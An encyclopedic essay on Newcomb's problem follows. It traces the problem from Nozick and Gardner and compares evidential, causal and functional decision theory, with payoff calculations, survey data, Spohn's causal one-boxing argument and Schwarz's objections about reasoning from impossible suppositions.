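# Newcomb's problem and choosing a decision procedure: prediction, policy and cooperation at a distance

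## Newcomb's problem and the two standard answers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. A person faces two boxes. One holds a small sum of money, and the other holds either a large sum or nothing, depending on what a very good predictor has already forecast about the person's choice. Two principles conflict here that agree in nearly all ordinary decisions, and philosophers have built rival theories of rational choice around the conflict.

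Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so they take only the box that may hold the large sum. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect, so they take both boxes. A more recent answer is that the person is choosing the output of a decision procedure, and a good predictor has already worked out that output. The same puzzle arises wherever one agent responds to a forecast of what another will do, even if the two never meet.

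William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick thought about it for about five years before publishing it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Martin Gardner introduced it to general readers in his July 1973 *Scientific American* column, and readers sent in more than 650 pages of letters. Nozick agreed to read them, and Gardner printed his comments the following year in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Nozick had hoped that somebody would solve the problem so that he could stop returning to it. He reported that the letters had only started him thinking again, and he returned to it in a 1993 book, as Schmidtz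 and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

### The set-up

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the problem as follows. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever she finds. A predictor who got 99% of similar past forecasts right has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would one-box, and otherwise left it empty. The chooser knows all this except what the forecast was.

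| | Opaque box is full (forecast: one-boxing) | Opaque box is empty (forecast: two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A statement this short leaves much open, and people who disagree about the answer have sometimes been picturing different problems. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out the conditions. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It bases its forecast on an examination of the chooser and perhaps on her history. Nobody can alter the boxes after the predictor has filled them. The chooser starts deliberating only after that, takes as much time as she likes, and can change her mind. She cares only about the money, values each further dollar as much as the last, and plays once, so she has no reputation to build. Nozick added a rule that the opaque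 box stays empty if the predictor foresees that she will leave her choice to a random event, such as a coin toss. Neal finds that rule unmotivated, though it rarely matters, since the usual arguments all give a person reason to prefer one option outright.

The 99% accuracy figure has to hold separately for people who take one box and for people who take two. If 990 people in every 1,000 two-box, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 99% of the time, yet each of the ten one-boxers opens an empty box. The figure also has to apply to the chooser given everything she knows about herself. If she knew that the forecast rested on a single question about her profession, and knew how most people in that profession choose, she could work out the contents of the box before choosing. Her own choice would then give her no further evidence about the contents, and the predictor's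 record with other people would be irrelevant.

### Expected utility and the evidential answer

Both theories rank acts by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an outcome matters to the chooser, and in this problem we can measure it in dollars. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The two theories agree on the probabilities here because the coin lands heads half the time whether or not anybody buys the ticket, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in Newcomb's problem.

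EDT weights each state of the world by its probability *given that one performs the act*. In symbols, where A is an act, S a state of the world, P(S | A) the probability of S given A, and u(A, S) the utility of doing A when S is the case:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum runs over all the states, which here are just "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty". Given that the chooser one-boxes, the probability is 0.99 that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box. Given that she two-boxes, the probability that the box is full is only 0.01. So:

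V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

On these figures, the expected payoff of one-boxing is ninety times that of two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares note one exception. If a person is already certain that she will two-box, probabilities conditional on her one-boxing are undefined, so she can't calculate an expected payoff for one-boxing.

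The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its classic form in 1965, willingly described it as ranking acts by their value as news. In a passage that *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes, he argued that a deliberating agent need not separate preferring an act as news from preferring it as an act, "for he makes the news."

### How good the predictor has to be

Stories about the problem tend to feature superhuman beings, which can make it look as though everything hangs on near-perfect foresight. It does not, at least where EDT is concerned. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing then has an evidential expected utility of 1,000,000R. Two-boxing has the certain $1,000 plus a chance of 1 − R at the million, or 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R). One-boxing comes out ahead when

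1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

2,000,000R > 1,001,000

R > 0.5005

A predictor who does barely better than a coin is enough.

| Accuracy R | V(one-boxing) | V(two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

If each dollar matters equally, the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two prizes. It rises to 0.55 if the opaque box might hold ten times as much as the transparent one, instead of a thousand times. The political scientist William Riker suggested to Gardner that one-boxers and two-boxers might simply value money differently, but Nozick answered that two people can agree about every ordinary gamble and still disagree about the boxes.

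Nozick thought that the predictor's accuracy mattered a great deal to people's judgement, and in 1969 he presumed that everybody would take both boxes if it were 0.6. Neal, also a two-boxer, disagrees and thinks that many people would still take one. Whatever people would choose, a committed follower of EDT has no grounds for changing sides between 0.99 and 0.6, since the same formula gives the same verdict at both. This makes the problem harder to dismiss as science fiction, because even if nobody could predict choices with 99% accuracy, an objector still has to say what to do when the predictor is right 60% of the time.

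### The causal answer

Followers of CDT object to the change of probabilities between the two lines of the evidential calculation. The chooser's act is evidence about what is in the box, but it has no effect on it. CDT therefore weights outcomes by what the act would bring about. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, start from the thought that a person weighing a decision should ask of each available act what would happen if she performed it. The answers are counterfactuals, sentences of the form "if I were to do A, then O would come about", which logicians abbreviate as A □→ O. As Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out their proposal, the expected utility of an act is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of the probability of that sentence multiplied by the value of the outcome:

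U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O)

Take the sentence "if I were to take only the opaque box, I would get $1,000,000". It is true if the box is already full and false if the box is empty. Its probability is therefore just the probability that the box is full; call this p. "If I were to take both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" is true in exactly the same circumstances, so its probability is p as well. That gives:

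U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the probability p that the opaque box is full. A chooser who thinks the box is almost certainly empty (p = 0.01) expects $10,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing. If she thinks it is almost certainly full (p = 0.99), she expects $990,000 and $991,000. The predictor's accuracy may affect her estimate of p, but it does not change the $1,000 difference.

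The two calculations differ in how they treat p. A follower of EDT uses a different value of p for each act. The $990,000 that EDT assigns to one-boxing is the causal figure at p = 0.99, and the $11,000 it assigns to two-boxing is the causal figure at p = 0.01. A follower of CDT uses one value of p for both acts, on the ground that the opaque box has the same contents whichever act the chooser picks.

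Two-boxers can admit that taking both boxes is bad news. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, separates an act's "auspiciousness", its value as news, from its "efficacy", its value in bringing about good outcomes. He thinks people feel torn over Newcomb's problem because one-boxing is more auspicious but two-boxing is more efficacious, and that efficacy should take priority when deciding what to do. Two-boxers also accept that one-boxers usually leave richer, since, as David Lewis writes in *Why Aincha Rich*, "the riches were reserved for the irrational."

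### The dominance argument

One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in both columns of the payoff table, and a person who reasons this way needs no probabilities. Nozick argued roughly that the predictor has already put the million in the opaque box or left it out, and either way both boxes together contain $1,000 more than that box alone. One reader suggested that the contents might be indefinite until somebody opened the box, like the path of an electron in quantum mechanics. Nozick replied with a variation in which the far side of the box is transparent and someone has been staring into it for a week, seeing either a million dollars or nothing. He doubted that the observer's presence changed the decision.

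Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, however, when the act affects the state. Someone leaving a bicycle outside a station might argue that a thief will take it or will not, and that in either case not bothering with the lock saves a minute. The argument fails because locking the bicycle makes theft less likely. Many of Gardner's correspondents thought that two-boxers were making the same mistake. On their view, dominance applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and a full box is far more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. They could also point out that independence returns if one divides up the possibilities differently:

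| | Forecast is correct | Forecast is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The probability of a correct forecast is 0.99 whichever act the chooser performs, but neither row of this table dominates the other. A two-boxer can reply that the act does affect these states, because once the contents of the box are in place, the choice between one box and two determines whether the forecast is correct.

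In his original essay, Nozick considered restricting dominance to cases where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, but he gave this up because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and any child of his will have the gene for it; T did not carry the gene. People who inherit the gene also inherit a leaning towards scholarly life. The son is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whoever his father was. He might reason that he should play baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he will die young. Nozick called such reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice of career changes his estimate of who his father is but has no effect on who his father is. The states are probabilistically dependent on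 the acts, yet dominance still seems the right guide. Nozick concluded that the test is whether an act influences a state, and by that test two-boxing is correct.

Nozick was careful not to overstate what the parallel proves. Whatever makes the career case clear and the boxes puzzling might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who argues from one to the other has to explain why one is harder. One-boxers have to explain something similar. One of them had told Gardner that the problem was equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and in the open, where taking one box is obviously right. Nozick asked why, if so, the original did not seem equally obvious. Because of the gene example, one-boxers also have to find a difference between a forecast of a choice and a hereditary cause of it, and show that the difference matters.

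### What people choose

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which answer it is. Later polls have been less evenly split, and the more popular answer depends on who is polled.

Of the first 148 letters to Gardner that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The remaining 22 proposed cheating or held that the set-up was impossible or contradictory. In a later count of 652 readers, 483 (74%) chose one box. In *The Obvious Problem That No One Can Agree On*, a 2026 video for the science channel Veritasium, Yost and Mebius reported more than 24,000 responses from the channel's audience, about two-thirds of them for one box. All of these people chose to respond, so they are not a random sample of the public.

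Professional philosophers lean the other way, towards two-boxing. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) analyse the 2020 PhilPapers Survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. Among the 1,071 respondents to its question on Newcomb's problem, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% two boxes and 31% some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped the question or did not feel familiar enough with it. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% chose two boxes and 21% one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Expertise may explain the gap, but so may the kind of person who takes up decision theory, or the views of those who teach it. On LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, both the local experts and the members favour one-boxing. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 726 people (61%) chose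 one box and 78 (7%) chose two in the forum's 2012 survey.

Controlled experiments suggest that lay opinion is fairly easy to change. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two, both with American participants recruited online. In the first, 84 of 99 people one-boxed, but in the second, 61 of 92 two-boxed. For the second, the experimenters added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine gathers its information before the person arrives, and they asked comprehension questions about all four possible outcomes instead of only the two in which the machine is right. They suspect that many one-boxers tacitly treat such a strong correlation as causal, and that thinking through the cases in which the machine is wrong makes people less likely to do this. That is plausible, but the second experiment also used a different recruitment service, and in each experiment they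 excluded around 70% of the original participants for failing attention or comprehension checks.

The same participants had to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice and say which choice they would rather learn they had made. A two-boxer who thinks as Joyce does should hope to hear that she one-boxed, since she would then almost certainly be rich. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers hoped to hear that they had two-boxed. Joyce's distinction between good news and good effects therefore does not seem to be what leads ordinary people to take both boxes.

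### Act, policy, disposition and decision procedure

Both standard theories evaluate single acts. Much of the later debate is about whether to evaluate something else instead, such as a policy, a disposition or a decision procedure. For example, a woman meets a friend at a café every Thursday at six. Leaving the office at half past five this Thursday is an *act*. If she leaves at half past five when it is dry and at a quarter past when it is raining, she is following a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to each observation she might make. Her punctuality is a *disposition*, a standing tendency that other people can detect. Her friend has noticed it and orders her coffee at ten to six, a few minutes before she arrives. Her *decision procedure* is the process that takes her from her beliefs (the walk takes twenty-five minutes, longer in the wet) and her goals (not to keep her friend waiting)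 to a departure time. It can be thought of as a function, since different beliefs or goals may produce a different time.

The friend is a predictor in a small way. The coffee is on the table before the woman opens the door, so nothing she does in the last few yards can cause it to be there. The friend has it ready because the woman is someone who turns up on time.

Several of Gardner's correspondents said they would try to become people who take one box if the predictor had not yet made the forecast when they began thinking about the problem, but would take both boxes if it had. Some hoped to become one-boxers and then switch to both boxes at the last moment, which Nozick observed underestimated the predictor. A follower of CDT can agree with the correspondents' distinction. Yudkowsky and Soares describe offering her a precommitment, a way of binding herself to a later act, before the predictor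 makes the forecast. She would accept, because binding herself to one-box causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and so makes the million much more likely. But if she received no such offer and is now standing in front of the boxes, CDT tells her to take both. Yudkowsky and Soares think she can get the benefit of the precommitment without having made one if she evaluates the output of her decision procedure instead of the physical act.

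## Newcomb's problem as a choice of decision procedure

Two calculators on opposite sides of the world each add 6288 and 1048, and both display 7336. Neither affects the other, but someone who has read one display can be almost certain what the other shows. Someone who imagines that the sum is 3159 has to imagine both displays changing, because if only one changed, that calculator would be broken.

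Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to explain how a choice can be linked to an earlier forecast of it. Their theory, functional decision theory (FDT), treats the chooser's decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function. A good predictor's model of her is like the second calculator. It returned "one box" or "two boxes" some time ago, and her own deliberation will almost certainly return the same answer. A follower of FDT therefore asks which output of her procedure would be best, given that the predictor's model very probably gives the same output, rather than what would happen if she acted differently while the forecast stayed the same.

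### Subjunctive dependence

Subjunctive dependence is the relation between two systems whose behaviour agrees because both compute, or represent, the same function. The definition has to include representing because a predictor need not run a copy of the chooser. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a mental model, a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper, as long as the predictor bases the forecast on it.

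Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays. Her note depends causally on the display, and it also depends on it subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. The two distant calculators have only the subjunctive relation. Human engineers who learned the same arithmetic built both, which might count as a common cause. But we would also expect our calculators to agree with a working one built on the far side of the universe by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves, and "cause" seems the wrong word for whatever explains that. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether functions exist in some deeper sense.

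A follower of FDT, like a follower of CDT, ignores coincidental correlations when she weighs her options. Suppose the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

The relation can also vary in strength. A cosmic ray might cause an error in one of the calculators, or the predictor might have an imperfect model of the chooser. The choice and the prediction then agree only with some probability, which is 99% in Newcomb's problem.

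### The rule and the two graphs

CDT and FDT can be written as two versions of one formula. Both use a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who draws a situation as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To *intervene* on a variable is to set its value by hand, disregard whatever normally determines it, and recompute only what lies downstream. A person who pushes a barometer's needle round to "storm" has intervened on the needle. She should change her mind about what a sailor reading the barometer will do, but not about the weather. Pearl writes an intervention as do(X = x), and the two rules are:

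CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

Here V is the payoff, and E(V | …) is its expected value after the intervention. P stands for the chooser's probabilities and G for her graph. The variable FDT(P, G) in her model of the world stands for whatever her decision procedure returns given those probabilities and that graph. So a follower of CDT intervenes on a physical fact about what her body does, while a follower of FDT intervenes on a logical fact about what a function returns.

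The model in the second rule contains a variable for the calculation that uses the model. The chooser can include this variable without knowing its value, so the self-reference does not make the procedure circular. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene that shows how to construct programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

"Functional Decision Theory" compares two imaginary people, Carl, who follows causal decision theory (CDT), and Fiona, who follows functional decision theory (FDT). In Carl's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from his predisposition to choose in a certain way to both his act and the forecast, and from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box. The contents and the act together determine the payoff. When Carl intervenes on his act, he cuts the arrow from his predisposition to the act, so supposing a different act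 doesn't change the predisposition or the contents of the box. The box is therefore equally likely to be full whether he supposes that he takes one box or two, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

Fiona's graph is almost the same as Carl's, but the output of her decision procedure replaces his predisposition. She intervenes on that output, one step further up than Carl does, and leaves both arrows below it intact.

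| Variable | Carl's intervention (CDT) | Fiona's intervention (FDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Predisposition, or output of the procedure | Stays as it was | She sets it |
| Act | He sets it | Changes with the output |
| Forecast | Stays as it was | Changes with the output, 99% of the time |
| Contents of the opaque box | Stay as they were | Change with the forecast |
| Payoff | Changes with the act alone | Changes with the act and the contents |

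Under Fiona's interventions, the box is 99% likely to be full if the output is "one box" and 1% likely if it is "two boxes". EDT uses the same probabilities, so it gives the same expected payoffs, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. (The paper misprints EDT's value for one-boxing as $999,000.) Fiona therefore also one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, provided the accuracy comes from modelling her procedure.

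EDT and FDT reach these numbers by different reasoning. Suppose a woman can pick up either a $1 note or a $100 note. If we learn that she took the $1, we may infer that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who is buying $1 notes for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100 and nothing else had changed, she would have been $99 poorer. EDT uses the first kind of reasoning, while CDT and FDT use the second. Fiona lets the contents of the box vary with her choice only because her graph has a path of arrows from her procedure to the box.

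Carl and Fiona can agree about every physical fact in the story and still disagree about which graph to use. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, diagnose the older dispute in much the same way, arguing that the two conflicting recommendations presuppose different Bayes nets (graphs of this sort with probabilities attached) relating the choice to the forecast. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett takes the central question to be which facts a chooser should hold fixed while she compares her options. Carl holds the forecast fixed, while Fiona holds the predictor's reliability about her fixed.

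### Dominance, the past and the nearly certain chooser

Carl can still appeal to dominance, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison already assumes CDT's way of constructing hypothetical scenarios, because it varies the act while holding the forecast fixed. They compare this to asking someone to imagine a working calculator displaying 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. FDT can have its own version of dominance, which holds fixed the link between output and forecast instead of the forecast itself. Under that version, switching from one box to two leaves the chooser worse off. Since every theory has its own version, they conclude that dominance cannot decide between the theories.

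That conclusion seems right, though it also means that a follower of FDT cannot appeal to her own version of dominance against Carl. The comparison with the calculator is more doubtful. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on the paper, Schwarz denies that followers of CDT imagine anything impossible here. When they consider taking one box, they imagine that the decision procedure returns "one box" and the body acts accordingly. If the box is still empty, the predictor has made a mistake. A predictor who is right 99% of the time does make mistakes, so the scenario is unlikely but possible. The calculator comparison fits a flawless predictor better than this one.

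Schwarz also appeals to ordinary English. If the opaque box is empty and somebody asks what you would get by taking only that box, the natural answer is "an empty box". He grants that, with a very reliable predictor, the question can also be read so that "a million" is the right answer, but he finds that reading much less salient when the predictor is less reliable. He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop all claims about what would happen if the person took one box, and to talk only about what would happen if FDT returned "one box".

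FDT does not require anyone to affect the past. Fiona agrees with Carl that no signal travels from her hand to the predictor. Her act and the forecast both depend on how her decision procedure works, which the predictor learned before she acted. She thinks it would be foolish to imagine her procedure producing a different output without also imagining that a good predictor would have foreseen it.

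Fiona can follow her own reasoning, so she is almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore about 99% sure that the opaque box is full. Carl would take the other $1,000 as well, however confident he was that the box was full. Fiona does not, because her 99% depends on her procedure returning "one box". In the scenario where she takes two boxes, her procedure returns "two boxes", and the probability of a full box is only 1%. She is therefore still comparing $990,000 with $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to mathematics, where if Fermat's last theorem were false, we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties too.

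A two-boxer will answer that the $1,000 is there whatever Fiona chooses, and that she is nearly certain she could take it as well as the million. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this but still advise taking only one box, and they would give the same advice to a chooser who could see the million inside it.

### From Drescher to functional decision theory

Philosophers and programmers had been working towards this view for years. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagined a chooser who has faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could. Each time he has found a note in the opaque box from a "Professor Laplace", who had foreseen what he would do. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causation", as a reader of Schwarz's post points out. If a man with a perfect clone kills a bird with a stone, he ensures that his clone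 kills one too.

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) approached Newcomb's problem through the question of free will. He wanted to show that people can make genuine choices in a mechanical and even deterministic universe, and he sketched computational models of choosing and of reasoning about what would happen if one took a given action. In his view, an act can entail something it does not cause, and this can be a good reason to perform it. He defended mechanical choice again in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*.

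The discussion moved to LessWrong that August. Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* there on the 13th, according to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai asked readers to imagine being a computer program S that receives an input X and has to return an output. If S returns Y instead of Z, every program that calls S on that input will run differently, and so will any program that calls another subroutine, S′, that always agrees with S. Dai called such effects the logical consequences of the output. He treated the physical universe as one more program with S somewhere inside it, and proposed that S should return the output with the best expected consequences. This was the first statement of what became updateless decision theory (UDT), although Dai did not yet use the name. Working out the logical consequences of an output requires beliefs about unproved mathematical facts.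 Dai did not know how to formalise these beliefs, so he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies them and described this as an open problem.

Six days later Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which proposed drawing a causal graph in Pearl's style, including a node for the logical output of one's own computation, and intervening on that node. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains why this leads to one-boxing. The chooser's act and the predictor's earlier act are both descendants of the computation, so both change when its output does. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) presented the theory as an extension of causal networks that can represent uncertainty about correlated computations, including the decision-maker. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher objected to Yudkowsky's rule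 that a choice determines every instance of the computation and of any other computation that depends on it.

FDT keeps the intervention on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a policy instead of a single act, but the difference does not matter in Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares (2020) present the theory to academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus* with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." They describe the theory as the product of largely unpublished conversations among several people.

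### Spohn's causal route to one box

One-boxing can be defended without logical variables. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but he came to think that complaining that the predictor rewards irrationality was self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that followers of CDT should take one box and can justify doing so with ordinary causes alone.

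His argument is easiest to see in the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised. A scientist promises a woman $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours and then wear off. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the money depends only on the scan, so by noon she will have no reason to drink. She can see this in advance, so it seems she can't honestly form the intention.

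Spohn thinks the usual picture of the puzzle has a variable for the act of drinking but lacks one for the decision, by which he means the whole state of beliefs, desires and intention that leads to the act. If she really decides before midnight, her decision causes both the result of the scan and the drinking. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness, she should decide to drink, and then drink the next day without reconsidering.

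Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the decision comes early enough to influence the forecast. Ellery Eells had already suggested that the forecast and the choice have an unknown common cause. In Eells's graph, this cause affects the act only through the chooser's decision. Once she knows her own state of mind, she learns nothing more about the forecast from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause. If the predictor detects it with 99% reliability, deciding to take one box has a causal expected payoff of $990,000, and deciding to take two has one of $11,000. If we leave the decision out of the graph, an arrow seems to run backwards from the act to the forecast, because the decision causes both. Spohn calls this a "shadow arrow".

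The difficulty is that, in the usual story, the chooser starts deliberating only after the predictor has filled the boxes, so any decision she reaches then comes too late to influence the prediction. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and merely discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to beliefs people hold without ever having thought about them, such as the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. A two-boxer can object that someone who discovers such a commitment can still ask whether to go through with it, since it has already had its effect on the predictor. For Spohn, having decided includes refusing to reconsider. This helps a person who did decide in that strong sense, but it gives no advice to anyone else.

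FDT needs no early decision, since a function has the same output whenever anyone evaluates it. But Spohn's account has the advantage that we can suppose, without contradiction, that a person committed to one box had instead been committed to two. In *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, Poellinger adds non-causal knowledge to a causal graph and also arrives at one-boxing.

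### Supposing the impossible

A fixed function has only one possible output on a given input. If Fiona's procedure returns "one box", there is no possible world in which it returns "two boxes" on the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is 3159. To evaluate two-boxing, she therefore has to suppose something logically impossible, which is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

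Their formula avoids the problem by taking the graph as given. If Fiona already knows what would vary with her output, she can calculate using Pearl's method. But Pearl also showed how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, and in 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for the arrows that lead out of a logical variable. They called the lack of one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

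They considered an obvious alternative, in which Fiona asks what would happen if she used a *different* decision function. That is possible to suppose, but the predictor has forecast the output of the function she actually uses. If she imagines only herself running another function, the forecast doesn't change and she will take both boxes. To avoid this, she has to imagine the predictor forecasting as if her actual function behaved differently, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

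One of Schwarz's worries about suppositions of this kind is that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive an absurdity, accepting whatever follows from the supposition. In the calculator example, if 6288 + 1048 were 3159, then 7336 would equal 3159. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 4177 = 0, and dividing by 4177 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0, so a box containing $1,000,000 contains the same as an empty one. If Fiona reasons like this, Schwarz says, she must conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

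Fiona could refuse to draw some of these conclusions, but then her beliefs within the supposition probably stop obeying the laws of probability. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since she could not calculate anything if she were unsure whether 0 = 1. Yet some of those truths logically entail that her function does not return "two boxes", so she is certain of them while denying something that follows from them. This also matters to the theory's foundations, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's representation theorem, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic conditions on preference and belief, covers FDT as it covers CDT. Schwarz points out that the theorem applies only to suppositions that keep a person's probabilities coherent.

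His remaining worry is how far the supposition reaches. People are used to supposing that a particular event went differently at a particular time, such as a match failing to light, but what FDT returns for a given problem has no time or place. Suppose FDT actually returns B for one problem and B′ for another. If we imagine it returning A for the first, it is unclear whether we may still assume that it returns B′ for the second. If we may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem.

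Schwarz does not see why Fiona should suppose a mathematical falsehood when she could suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." Agents who choose A and agents who don't are both possible, so she would not be supposing anything impossible. He is puzzled that Yudkowsky and Soares have Fiona hold fixed that she follows FDT, since some agents who choose A might follow another theory.

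In Newcomb's problem, his suggestion seems to do what Fiona needs. If she had been the kind of agent who takes two boxes, a predictor who examined her would probably have noticed and left the opaque box empty. The objection to imagining a different decision function does not apply either, as long as we suppose that she was already different before the examination, because the predictor would then have examined a different sort of person. His suggestion looks less adequate for systems that have never had contact with her. Suppose that a machine on the far side of the universe runs Fiona's procedure. If she were a different kind of agent, there is no obvious reason why the machine would be different too. FDT covers this case because its supposition is about the function, and any argument for cooperating with agents one will never meet relies on cases like this.

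Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled claims, such as the twin prime conjecture, even though either the claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. Fiona needs only enough of this skill to judge how one predictor's forecast would change if her procedure had a different output. People already do something similar when they notice that someone is anticipating them. The comparison with unsettled conjectures is fair while Fiona is still deliberating and does not know what her procedure will return. It is weaker once she is almost certain, because she is then closer to a mathematician asking what else would be true if a proven theorem were false.

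Soares makes a bolder reply in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that any deterministic chooser has to imagine impossibilities, because it considers several acts but will perform only one. He thinks the choice of which impossibilities to imagine is what matters, and that CDT has the chooser imagine the wrong ones when accurate predictors are present.

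This treats Carl's case and Fiona's as more alike than they are. In a deterministic world, the actual past and the laws of nature together rule out Carl's taking one box, but there is a possible world with a slightly different past in which he takes it. No change to the past would make 6288 + 1048 equal 3159. Soares makes the two cases look alike by assuming a complete formal specification of the agent and the universe, under which every act but one is inconsistent. A follower of CDT need not hold all of that fixed while she deliberates.

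Levinstein and Soares made some progress in 2020 by stating the rule as Schwarz had recommended, in terms of what would happen if the procedure returned a given act. They also require any acceptable theory of these suppositions to imply that if one instance of a function returned a certain output on a certain input, all its other instances would too. This condition is enough for exact copies, but most predictors have only an approximate model of the person they are predicting, so FDT also needs an account of when two different procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. They say they have neither this account nor a full theory of logically impossible suppositions. Barnett tries to avoid a new kind of dependence by proposing a policy-based version of CDT that keeps causal dependence and still gives weight to predictors and simulations.

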